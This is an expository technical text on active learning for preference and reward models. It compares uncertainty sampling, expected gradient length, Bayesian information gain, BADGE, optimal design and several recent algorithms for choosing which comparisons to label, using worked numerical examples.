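Before anyone labels a comparison, the expected squared length of its gradient is q(1 − q)‖f₁ − f₂‖², as derived above. The best-known active learning criteria each use a different part of this expression, and they can lead to different choices even in simple cases.

Suppose a reward model scores solutions to the divisor problem using only two features. The first is length in hundreds of words, with a weight of 0.5, and the second is whether the solution includes a check of its final answer, with a weight of 1. Most of the earlier labels compared solutions of different lengths, so the developer knows the first weight well (standard deviation 0.1) and the second poorly (standard deviation 1). The developer can collect one more label and has two candidate pairs. In pair A, one solution is 400 words longer and the two are otherwise alike, so the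 preference margin is 2 and q = 0.88. In pair B, the solutions are equally long but only one includes a check, so the margin is 1 and q = 0.73.

### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling picks the example whose label the model is least sure of. Three common measures of uncertainty are the probability of the most likely label (lower is less certain), the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels (smaller is less certain), and the entropy of the prediction, −Σ p log p (higher is less certain). With two possible labels, all three depend only on how far either label's probability is from 0.5, so they rank examples in the same order. With more labels, they can differ. A prediction of 50%, 49% and 1% has a smaller gap than one of 40%, 30% and 30%, but the second has higher entropy.

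For a comparison, q(1 − q) also gives the same order. It is 0.20 for pair B and 0.10 for pair A, so uncertainty sampling picks B. q(1 − q) is the first factor of the expected squared gradient. Uncertainty sampling does not use the second factor, which is how much the two responses differ. Suppose a third pair, C, has solutions that differ only in length, by ten words. Its q is 0.51 and its q(1 − q) is 0.25, so uncertainty sampling ranks it above both A and B, even though the gradient would have a length of only about 0.05 whichever solution the person chose.

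### Expected gradient length

Settles and two co-authors proposed in 2007 to choose the example with the longest expected gradient, averaging over the possible labels according to the model's own predictions. Huang, Child and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning for Speech Recognition*, used the square of the length instead:

$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\|^2$$

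For a comparison, this is exactly q(1 − q)‖f₁ − f₂‖². The value is 1.68 for pair A, 0.20 for B and 0.0025 for C, so the choice is now A.

That result depends on the units. If the reward model measured length in thousands of words, with a weight of 5, its predictions would stay the same. But pair A's feature difference would shrink from 4 to 0.4 and its score would fall to 0.017, so pair B would rank first. A neural network's parameters have no natural units either, so any ranking by gradient length partly reflects how the network is built.

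Expected gradient length has still worked in practice. Huang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 190 hours of transcribed audio and used it to choose clips from a pool of another 1,700 hours. A clip has far too many possible transcriptions to average over, so they used the 100 most likely. After they added 20% of the pool, the character error rate was 9.59% with expected gradient length, 10.84% with random choice and about 10.2% with two uncertainty measures. They conclude that the method halves the labelling needed, which slightly overstates the saving, because random choice with 40% of the pool reached a lower error rate of 9.28%. The ranking by gradient length was essentially uncorrelated with the ranking by entropy.

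Their theoretical argument starts from the variance of the trained model's loss on test data. Reducing it properly requires the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is hard to work with, so they maximise the matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) instead. This can lead to choosing a much less useful label. In the example, the precision of a weight is 1 divided by its variance, so it is 100 for length and 1 for checking. A label for pair A adds 1.68 to the precision of the length weight, and a label for pair B adds 0.20 to that of the checking weight. A therefore increases the trace over eight times as much as B, but it reduces the variance of the length weight only from 0.0100 to 0.0098, while B reduces the variance of the checking weight from 1 to 0.84.

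Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance*, justify selecting examples with long gradients differently. They estimate how much the test loss would change without a given training example, using a dot product between that example's gradient and the test gradients, with the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix in between. They then bound the dot product by a product of lengths and conclude that examples with long gradients improve test performance. However, the bound ignores the angle, and an example whose gradient is at right angles to the direction that would reduce test loss doesn't help, however long the gradient is.

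Wang and colleagues report better results than rival methods on image classification and segmentation, but one of their two scores uses the gradient of the prediction's entropy instead of the gradient of the loss. In a two-label logistic model with margin m, the entropy gradient has length |m| q(1 − q)‖f₁ − f₂‖, which is zero when the two labels are equally likely (q = 0.5). Good results with this score are therefore weak evidence for expected gradient length.

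### Expected information gain

A more principled criterion measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This requires a probability distribution over parameter values, called the posterior, rather than a single best estimate. The expected information gain is the posterior's current entropy minus its expected entropy after the label is observed.

Computed directly, this needs a new posterior for every candidate and every possible label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided the cost by using the fact that information is symmetric: the label tells as much about the parameters as the parameters tell about the label. So

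$$I(y;\theta\mid x) = H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big]$$

where H is entropy and the averages are over the current posterior. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction. The second is the average entropy of the predictions that individual parameter values make. The difference is large when plausible parameter values make confident but conflicting predictions, which is why the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

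The first term alone is ordinary entropy sampling. Subtracting the second removes the irreducible part of the uncertainty. For both coins from the background section, the prediction for the next flip is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). For the coin with only four flips, the second term is 0.617, so the expected information from the next flip is 0.076 nats. For the coin with a thousand flips, it is 0.0005 nats, about 150 times less. Entropy sampling can't distinguish the two cases, and Houlsby and colleagues point out that it may repeatedly query regions where the labels are simply noisy. They also extend the method to comparisons by treating each pair as a single input whose label depends on the difference between two hidden scores.

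For a reward model that is linear in its features and has a roughly Gaussian posterior, a general formula from Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, reduces to

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + q(1-q)\,v\big), \qquad v = (f_1-f_2)^\top\, \Sigma\, (f_1-f_2)$$

where Σ is the posterior covariance of the parameters and v is the resulting variance of the margin. This replaces the squared length ‖f₁ − f₂‖² with a length that counts each direction according to how uncertain it still is. It is also independent of units, since a change of units alters the features and the covariance in opposite ways.

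| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the solutions | 400 words | one checks its answer | 10 words |
| Predicted preference q | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty, q(1 − q) | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.25** |
| Expected squared gradient length | **1.68** | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| Variance of the margin, v | 0.16 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.008 | **0.090** | 0.00001 |

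Each criterion chooses a different pair. Information gain favours B because the earlier labels say little about how much people value a check. (Integrating numerically for pair B gives 0.081 nats, so the approximation is about 10% too high.)

For neural networks, the approximations are much rougher. Kirsch and Gal trained a small network on 80 images of handwritten digits and compared information gain computed from its predictions with estimates from the Fisher information of its last layer. The rank correlation was 0.955, but the estimates were not usable as amounts of information because they can exceed 2.3 nats, the most a ten-way label can carry. Ranking candidates requires only the correct order, so the estimates may still be useful for that, but this was one small test on an easy dataset.

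A label may give information about the parameters that is of little use, such as the weight of a feature that almost never appears in practice. Kirsch and Gal therefore also discuss expected predictive information gain, which measures how much a candidate's label would reduce uncertainty about the labels of a chosen set of target examples. In the digit experiment, this measure ranked candidates almost the same way as information gain about the parameters did, with a rank correlation of 0.984, but the candidates and targets came from the same source.

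### Why a long gradient can carry little information

Kirsch and Gal connect the two criteria with an approximate inequality:

$$2\,I(y;\theta\mid x)\;\lesssim\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The derivation shows why this does not justify using gradient length as an easily computed substitute for information gain. Let P be the precision matrix of the current posterior (the inverse of Σ) and F the Fisher information in the new label.

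1. With a Gaussian posterior, the information gain is about ½ log det(P + F) − ½ log det P. The second term is the same for all candidates and goes into the constant.
2. Dropping the off-diagonal entries of P + F can only make its determinant larger. What remains is half the sum of log(P_kk + F_kk) over the parameters k.
3. Since log u ≤ u − 1, each of these logarithms is at most P_kk + F_kk − 1.
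4. The P_kk are the same for all candidates, so they also go into the constant. The F_kk add up to the expected squared gradient length.

The third step discards what the model has already learned. For pair A, the label raises the precision of the length weight from 100 to 101.68. This increases the logarithm of the precision by only 0.017, but the bound counts the full increase of 1.68. With the constant included, the upper bounds on the information gain are 48.0 nats for pair A and 47.3 for pair B, although a label with two possible values can't provide more than 0.69 nats. Both bounds are valid, but they rank the pairs in the wrong order.

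The same paper gives a much tighter bound, half the trace of FP⁻¹, which for a comparison is ½ q(1 − q)v. This bound is 0.008 for pair A and 0.098 for pair B. Expected gradient length ranks pairs in the same order when the posterior is equally uncertain in every direction, as it might be before any labels arrive.

Noisy labels cause a related problem. When people are evenly split on a pair, q(1 − q) stays at its maximum, so the expected squared gradient doesn't fall no matter how many labels the developer collects. But v shrinks with each label, and so does the information gain.

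The labels may also be noisier than the reward model assumes. If annotators answer at random half the time, a label for a pair with q = 0.5 carries only a quarter of the Fisher information that the Bradley–Terry formula implies. The expected gradient length doesn't change, since it comes from the reward model's own predictions. Information gain doesn't account for this noise either, unless the probability model for labels includes the careless answers. The same problem may have affected some of the speech clips. The clips with long expected gradients but low entropy were short recordings of background noise or filler words, and Huang and colleagues could not say whether they were useful examples or noisy outliers.

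### Batches and BADGE

Retraining after every label is usually impractical, so developers choose examples to label in batches. Taking the highest-scoring examples tends to produce near-duplicates. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that applications of BALD usually select batches this way, which amounts to scoring a batch by the sum of its members' scores. Ten copies of pair B would have a total score of 0.90 nats, but their joint information gain is ½ log(1 + 10 × 0.197) ≈ 0.54 nats, because each label makes the others less informative. In general, the joint score for a batch uses the log-determinant of the combined information matrix (the quantity in D-optimal experimental design), which accounts for this overlap, whereas the trace adds up the separate contributions.

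Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, deal with duplicates through the gradients themselves. Their method, BADGE, represents each unlabelled example by the gradient it would produce in the network's last layer if the model's most likely label were correct. Let p_i be the predicted probability of label i and z(x) the input to the last layer. For any label y, the squared length of this gradient is

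$$\|g_x^{\,y}\|^2 = \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big)\,\|z(x)\|^2$$

Only the term −2p_y depends on the label, so the most likely label gives the shortest gradient. BADGE uses that label, so the gradient length it computes is a lower bound on the length of the last-layer gradient that the true label will produce. The bound is loosest when the model is confident and wrong. With two labels, if the model gives 95% to the wrong one, the true gradient is 19 times as long as the one BADGE computes.

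BADGE then draws a batch with k-means++, a procedure originally used to choose starting points for clustering. It draws the first example at random and each further one with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. It almost never draws a near-duplicate of an earlier choice, because the two gradients are almost the same. Examples on which the model is confident all have gradients close to zero, so after drawing one of them the procedure rarely draws another.

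Ash and colleagues tested seven selection methods on 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. With batches of 100 or 1,000, BADGE and margin-based uncertainty sampling did best. With batches of 10,000, margin sampling fell behind while BADGE remained among the best. Selecting only for diversity often did worse than random choice on complex data unless the network was convolutional. The comparisons cover only budgets where accuracy was still rising, because with enough labels all the methods, including random choice, reached similar accuracy.

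Kirsch and Gal interpret BADGE as approximate information gain with an uninformative prior, in which P is almost zero. BADGE thus avoids redundancy within a batch but has no direct record of which directions earlier batches covered. In the example with two features, it would still assign pair A a longer gradient than pair B.

### Selection changes the objective

A selection rule applied throughout training also changes where the training ends up. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, worked this out for a classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a score S(x, θ) and predicts the label from its sign. The goal is to minimise the zero-one loss, the fraction of examples the classifier gets wrong. Minimising it directly is intractable, so training uses a smooth substitute such as the logistic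 loss.

The first step concerns retraining. Let θ_old be the parameters before the new label arrives. They minimise the total training loss (plus a penalty on large parameters), so the gradient of that total is zero. Adding a labelled example z adds just one term, whose gradient is the only one left. Solving for the new minimum gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - M^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

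where M is the average curvature matrix of the total loss between the old and new parameters. Full retraining with one more example is thus equivalent to one gradient step on that example, multiplied by a matrix. Such a matrix is called a preconditioner. It changes the size and direction of the step, but the step still reduces the new example's loss if it is small enough.

The second step is to average over the examples that might come next. If they are drawn at random, the average gradient is that of the ordinary training loss over the whole population. Under uncertainty sampling, the learner labels only examples whose score is within a small distance r of zero. The logistic loss is almost a straight line there, so examples whose scores are equally sensitive to the parameters have gradients of about the same size. A gradient step on each example moves its score towards its label, so the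 average gradient depends on which label is more common near the boundary.

The zero-one loss changes in the same way. Moving the boundary slightly affects only the examples it passes over, and the error falls if more of them become correct than incorrect. Mussmann and Liang define a smoothed zero-one loss Z_r, in which an example counts as fully right or wrong only if its score is further than about r from zero, and prove that

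$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla \ell(z,\theta)] = \eta\,\nabla Z_r(\theta), \qquad \eta > 0$$

The proof assumes that the loss is exactly linear near zero. For the logistic loss, this assumption introduces a small error that vanishes as r shrinks. A further proof shows that, with enough regularisation and a large enough set of random initial labels, each step reduces Z_r on average and the process converges to a point where the gradient of Z_r is zero.

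The learner minimises one loss on the examples it has chosen, and in doing so follows the gradient of a different loss, the zero-one loss, on the population. This can help, because the zero-one loss is closer to the real goal. But it also has local minima, and the learner can get stuck in a bad one.

Mussmann and Liang demonstrated both outcomes with a linear classifier and four clusters of points in a cross, two of each class. No straight line separates the classes. Each of the four local minima misclassifies one cluster, with errors of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Minimising the logistic loss on all the data gives about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started from two labelled points, one per class, and could converge to any of the four minima depending on which points these were. Its error could be half or double that of training on all the data, and further labels near the boundary would not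 have helped.

They then ran uncertainty sampling to convergence on 22 real datasets, starting from random sets of 13 sizes between 2 and 7,000, with ten runs for each size. Some runs ended with a lower error than training on the full dataset, but for most datasets the average error was higher than with random sampling at most initial sizes. The average error and its spread both fell considerably as the initial set grew. The experiments measured the final error and not how quickly it fell, so they don't show whether uncertainty sampling saves labels early on. The results are evidence against starting from one or two labels per class, which was common practice.

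Earlier results had been mixed. In Lewis and Gale's original experiments, a classifier trained on 999 selected examples beat one trained on all 319,463 in six of ten categories. In 2006, Schütze and colleagues described a "missed cluster effect", in which the learner queries no examples from an entire group because it is already confident about them.

*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (Liu and Li, 2023) generalises the argument. If the learner queries an example with probability U, the average update is U times the ordinary gradient, and for many rules this product is itself the gradient of another loss. Suppose U is the probability of the less likely label. Without selection, a confident mistake, whose true label has a predicted probability of 5%, has a weight of 0.95 in the gradient, and a borderline example at 50% has a weight of 0.5. Multiplying by U reduces these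 weights to 0.048 and 0.25, so the confident mistake now has about a fifth of the borderline example's weight. The new loss is also no longer convex, so it can have bad local minima.

Liu and Li show that, for a single input whose true label probability is p, predicting p remains optimal under selection as long as U is never zero. A model flexible enough to fit every input separately would therefore have the same optimum with or without selection. A restricted model has to accept larger errors on some inputs to reduce errors on others, and U changes how much each input's errors count. Choosing prompts by pass rate reweights the reinforcement learning objective in a similar way.

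Weighting each selected example's loss by 1/U, where U is its probability of selection, is a standard correction that restores the original objective on average. But an example that had a 5% chance of selection gets a weight of 20, so a few unlikely selections can dominate an update. The correction also cannot work for a rule that never selects some examples, such as one that always takes the most uncertain ones.

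## Choosing which comparisons to label for a reward model

The information gain from a comparison depends on q(1 − q), which any reward model provides, and on v, the remaining uncertainty about the preference margin. Because an ordinary reward model doesn't estimate v, developers have two main options: train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, or treat the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features and calculate v directly. They also have to decide what the reward model is for, because the labels that help identify the best response are not always the ones that make every score accurate.

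### Finding the best response or scoring them all

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the gambler picks two options on each turn and learns only which one won, without seeing a payout. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) credit Yue and co-authors with the first study of this problem, for situations where people can easily compare two options but absolute scores have no clear meaning. In the contextual version, each duel comes with a context. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the options are responses to it.

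Without numeric rewards, "best" needs a definition. A Condorcet winner beats each other option more than half the time. A Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. These can be different options. If A beats B 51% of the time and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C, then A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average chance of winning is about 75%, compared with 51% for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two definitions always agree because the option with the highest hidden score wins by both.

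A developer who only wants the clearest of the eight solutions to the divisor problem doesn't need to know which of two poor solutions is worse. Training a policy requires more, because GRPO compares every rollout with the group average, so an error in the score of a mediocre solution also changes the update. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes a similar point with three responses to one prompt. A reward model that identifies the best response scores perfectly on the usual bandit measure, even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

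A rule meant to find the best option can still use many labels on poor ones. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) describes a rule for finding the best option in each context that samples pairs in proportion to the variance of their labels. An evenly matched pair has a variance of 0.25, while a pair in which one option wins 90% of the time has a variance of 0.09, so the even pair gets nearly three times as many comparisons. It gets them even if both options are poor.

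### Disagreement between reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the labelled comparisons. To choose new queries, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each reward model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions.

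This is a rough substitute for information gain. If the reward models' margins for a pair have variance v, their predicted probabilities have a variance of about

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) \approx [q(1-q)]^2\, v$$

The information gain is about ½ q(1 − q)v when it is small. Disagreement has an extra factor of q(1 − q), so it gives more weight to close pairs. Both measures rank pairs A, B and C from the previous section in the same order, with B first.

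Christiano and colleagues tested whether the selection helped by replacing it with random queries, using 700 labels on the robot tasks (averaged over five runs) and 5,500 labels on the Atari games (averaged over three). They report that selection "in some tasks ... actually impairs performance". Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, summarises the results as an improvement on some tasks and no significant difference or even harm on others. Inconsistent annotators can't explain these mixed results, because the labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

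The follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dropped the method and chose clips at random, because using the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had worked no better than random selection and had slowed down the reward model's updates. Reducing the number of labels would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25.

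One possible explanation is that three reward models are too few. If each model votes for one clip, the vote can only be unanimous or two to one, so many candidates tie. Clarke tested seven explanations on a pole-balancing task and small grid worlds, including poor uncertainty estimates and overly large batches. The benefit of selection depended on how many preferences a good reward model needed and how often the agent produced informative behaviour. Selection can help little if almost any labels are enough or if the agent rarely does anything unusually informative.

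The size of the pool that queries are chosen from may matter as well. In a maze task from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 queries. Choosing by disagreement did slightly worse than choosing at random when 15 queries were taken from one person's pool, slightly better when the six pools were combined, and consistently better on the original dataset, which was far larger. The differences on human labels were small, but the pattern makes sense because a larger pool is more likely to contain exceptional queries.

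*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts need a paid label. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are spread over many responses, a labeller compares two of them. If the votes mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the paid ones so that they don't learn from their own predictions.

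AERO also discards pairs that look like toss-ups. It averages the entropy of the individual reward models' predictions and drops a pair if the average exceeds 0.6 nats, which corresponds to predictions between 29% and 71%. BALD subtracts this same average to remove irreducible uncertainty. But predictions near 50% may also mean that none of the reward models has yet learned the feature that separates the two responses, in which case the filter discards a useful comparison.

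On two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO achieved higher win rates than three other methods given the same number of labels, up to about 30,000. Its lead was smallest over SEA, which also uses an ensemble to select comparisons. A reward model replaced human annotators, who would be less consistent, and also determined the win rates, so the experiment shows how efficiently each method learned that reward model's preferences.

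### Optimal design

The second way to estimate v comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and write z = f₁ − f₂ for the difference between the features of two responses. The information collected so far is the matrix

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_s q_s(1-q_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the labelled comparisons, q_s is the predicted preference for comparison s, and λI is a small starting amount that makes H invertible. The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the feature weights, so the uncertainty about a new pair's margin is v = zᵀH⁻¹z.

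*D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights. *G-optimal* design minimises the largest v among the candidate pairs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two goals lead to the same ideal proportions of measurements for ordinary linear regression, but they can still lead to different choices when a developer picks one label at a time.

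The greedy D-optimal rule picks the comparison that raises log det H the most. Adding one comparison raises it by

$$\log\big(1 + q(1-q)\, z^\top H^{-1} z\big)$$

which is twice the approximate information gain from the previous section. The usual greedy rule for the G-optimal goal is simpler. It labels the pair with the largest v.

For example, suppose there are two features and past labels have produced H = diag(25, 0.25), so the first weight is known much more precisely than the second. In one candidate pair, the responses differ by one unit of the first feature, and the reward model predicts a 50/50 split. In another, they differ by one unit of the second feature, and the predicted split is 90/10. Selecting by uncertainty alone would favor the even pair, because its q(1 − q) is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the lopsided pair. But labeling the even pair would raise log det H by only log(1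 + 0.25/25) ≈ 0.01, while labeling the lopsided pair would raise it by log(1 + 0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.31. It would take 36 labels on even pairs of this kind to match the gain from one label on the lopsided pair.

The G-optimal rule also picks the lopsided pair, whose v is 4, compared with 0.04 for the even pair. The two rules would disagree if the lopsided pair's predicted split were 99.9/0.1. Its gain would then be only 0.004, less than the even pair's, because its label would almost certainly be the expected one. Its v would remain 4, so the G-optimal rule would still pick it.

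### Active preference optimisation

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, turn the largest-v rule into an algorithm with a guarantee. Each round of active preference optimisation (APO) has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all the labels so far.
2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the largest √v.
3. Among these pairs, choose the one with the largest √v over all prompts.
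4. Ask a person to compare its two responses, and add the comparison to H.

After T labels, the algorithm averages the weights from all rounds. The final policy returns the response with the highest score under the averaged weights.

The guarantee concerns the suboptimality gap R(T), which is the difference in true score between the best response and the policy's choice, on the prompt where that difference is largest. With high probability, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the weights,

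$$R(T) \lesssim d\,\sqrt{\kappa / T}$$

where d is the number of features and κ is the largest possible value of 1/(q(1 − q)) over all pairs. If margins can reach 2, κ is about 9.5, and if they can reach 5, it is about 150. Halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

The proof uses the fact that the error for any prompt is at most its √v times a bound on the error in the weights. APO always labels the pair with the largest √v, so no other pair is more uncertain than the one it chooses. Each label reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, and there are only d directions, so the largest √v must shrink at a rate of about 1/√T.

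Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a gap that APO would avoid. They construct N prompts with two responses each. The responses differ in the same way for every prompt except one, which depends on a second direction that labels on the other prompts give no information about. When there are far fewer labels than prompts, random choice will probably miss this prompt, and the fitted reward model then scores the wrong response to it higher. APO would choose it by the second label, because it has the largest v once an ordinary prompt has been labeled.

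With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, random choice fails in this way with at least 90% probability, and the gap is about 6.9. That gap is for the worst prompt only, and the average loss over all 1,000 prompts is about 0.007. The proof also requires the number of labels to be much smaller than the number of prompts, so it doesn't show that random choice keeps failing as labels accumulate. If every important direction is common in the pool, random choice also reduces the error at a rate of about 1/√T. The case for APO is therefore strongest when rare kinds of prompt matter, as in safety testing.

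The practical version of APO collects labels in batches and leaves the factor q_s(1 − q_s) out of H, so its choices depend only on the features. A developer could therefore choose all the comparisons before collecting any labels. This version also doesn't update H within a batch, so it can choose near-duplicates, the problem that BatchBALD and BADGE address.

In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film-review completions. A GPT-2 reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. When APO chose 10% of the pairs, a policy trained with the resulting reward model beat a policy trained with the best reward model from random selection, 60% to 40%.

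The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. APO again won 60% to 40%, but Das and colleagues had built the training pool so that careful selection would matter. Pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with 43% of the data they sorted, and they note that random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a setting. The result shows that APO can cope with a pool full of close pairs, but it is weaker evidence of how much labeling APO would save on an ordinary dataset.

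### Comparing against a random opponent

Mehta and colleagues had earlier proposed AE-Borda, a different algorithm for contextual dueling bandits. It estimates each response's Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn response, with a confidence interval. For each prompt, it subtracts the highest lower limit of any response from the highest upper limit, and it chooses the prompt with the largest difference. It then compares the response that has the highest upper limit to a random one.

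AE-Borda targets uncertainty about the best response by choosing the prompt with the largest difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. Suppose one prompt has two responses with intervals of 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.6. The difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Another prompt has intervals of 0.75 to 0.80 and 0.1 to 0.7. Its second response has the widest interval of the four but can't be the best, so the difference is only 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. AE-Borda therefore chooses the first prompt, while a rule based only on the widest interval would choose the second.

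For a reward that is linear in d features, the suboptimality gap is at most proportional to d log T/√T, about the same rate as for APO. The proof assumes that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same class of smooth functions. Das and colleagues object that this assumption generally fails for linear rewards, because the Borda score averages a nonlinear function of the features. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than usual, but in numerical checks the Borda score was almost always at least as smooth as the reward.

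Das and colleagues also object to choosing the opponent at random. If the opponent is obviously bad, the first response nearly always wins and the label provides little information. For text, this would make the method useless, since people can immediately tell a random string of tokens from an answer. The language-model version of AE-Borda, which updates the policy by DPO, therefore draws opponents from a trained model. In eight combinations of model and dataset, it beat random selection mainly late in training, though Mehta and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy.

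### Stopping once the winner is clear

D-optimal and G-optimal rules keep refining the estimate of a pair's margin even after its winner is clear. In the worked example, greedy D-optimal selection would label the lopsided pair 98 times before first labelling the even one, assuming the predictions stayed at 90/10 and 50/50. Few developers need such a precise estimate of how strongly people prefer the better response.

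Zhao and Jun instead set the goal of identifying the winner of every pair. If the whole confidence interval for a margin is above zero, the first response is the winner and the pair needs no more labels, however wide the interval is. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

$$D(z) - |\hat m(z)|$$

where D(z) is half the width of the confidence interval and m̂(z) is the estimated margin. Uncertainty sampling uses only the second term, and the G-optimal rule uses only the first.

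With 95% intervals, D(z) is about 2√v. The even pair in the example scores 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and the lopsided pair, whose margin is 2.2, scores 4 − 2.2 = 1.8. Like optimal design, the rule starts with the lopsided pair, but after four labels that pair's score falls to 0.36 and the rule switches to the even pair. After seven labels, the lopsided pair's interval no longer includes zero.

If people are evenly split on a pair, the interval will always include zero, so this rule will keep giving the pair a positive score however many labels the developer buys. Zhao and Jun avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that every true margin differs from zero. Real pools contain many near-ties, so in practice a developer would need to cap the number of labels per pair or treat margins below some small threshold as ties.

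They also derive the ideal proportions in which to label the pairs. Let w be a set of proportions, v_w(z) the margin variance per label under those proportions, and m(z) the true margin. The best choice of w achieves

$$\rho^* = \min_w\, \max_z\, \frac{v_w(z)}{m(z)^2}$$

G-optimal design has no such denominator. Dividing by the squared margin means that a pair with half the margin needs four times the precision.

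The true margins are unknown at the start, so the full algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the margins, removes the pairs with clear winners, recalculates the proportions for the rest and halves the margin that counts as clear. The formula for the confidence intervals is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on their labels, so at the end the algorithm collects new labels for all the chosen pairs and fits the final reward model to those.

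The method needs roughly ρ* labels, plus terms that grow with d², all multiplied by logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun prove that no method can reliably reach the goal with fewer than about 8κ_Bρ* labels, up to a logarithmic factor, where κ_B is the value of q(1 − q) at the largest true margin. For margins up to 2, this lower bound is 0.84ρ*, so the leading term is close to the best possible. For margins up to 5, the bound is only 0.05ρ*.

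The other terms can be very large. For 100 pairs with 15 features, as in Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, the theory requires about six million labels for the warm-up phase alone if the permitted failure probability is 5%. The version they ran used 75. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing which pairs to label than for estimating how many labels are needed.

The paper's clearest comparison with G-optimal selection uses d pairs, each depending on its own feature. Every margin is 1 except one, which has a small value ε. G-optimal selection spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them, while the new greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. A margin of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer one response and 47.5% the other. Most of the 10,000 labels are necessary only because the goal requires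 finding the right winner even for this pair, where a mistake lowers the score by only 0.1. A developer who could tolerate that mistake would need far fewer labels under either rule.

In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the same Anthropic dialogue data as Das and colleagues. They labelled pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their greedy rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice, APO, D-optimal design and two other baselines. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, whereas uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This fits the formula, since the greedy rule combines the terms those two methods use.

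Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks, and both favoured the new rule over all five baselines on average. The gains over D-optimal design were among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves a policy trained with it.

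The synthetic test, which used the full algorithm, shows that uncertainty sampling can fail badly. Of the 100 pairs, 40 had small margins and differed from one another in only one direction besides the reward's own. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these pairs, which gave little information about the other directions, so many of the easy pairs still had wide intervals after 20,000 labels.

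### When the features change

APO's guarantee and Zhao and Jun's results assume that the features stay fixed and only their weights change. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) similarly trains an ensemble of small networks on the output of a frozen language model. But Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train a reward model's whole network, which changes the features too.

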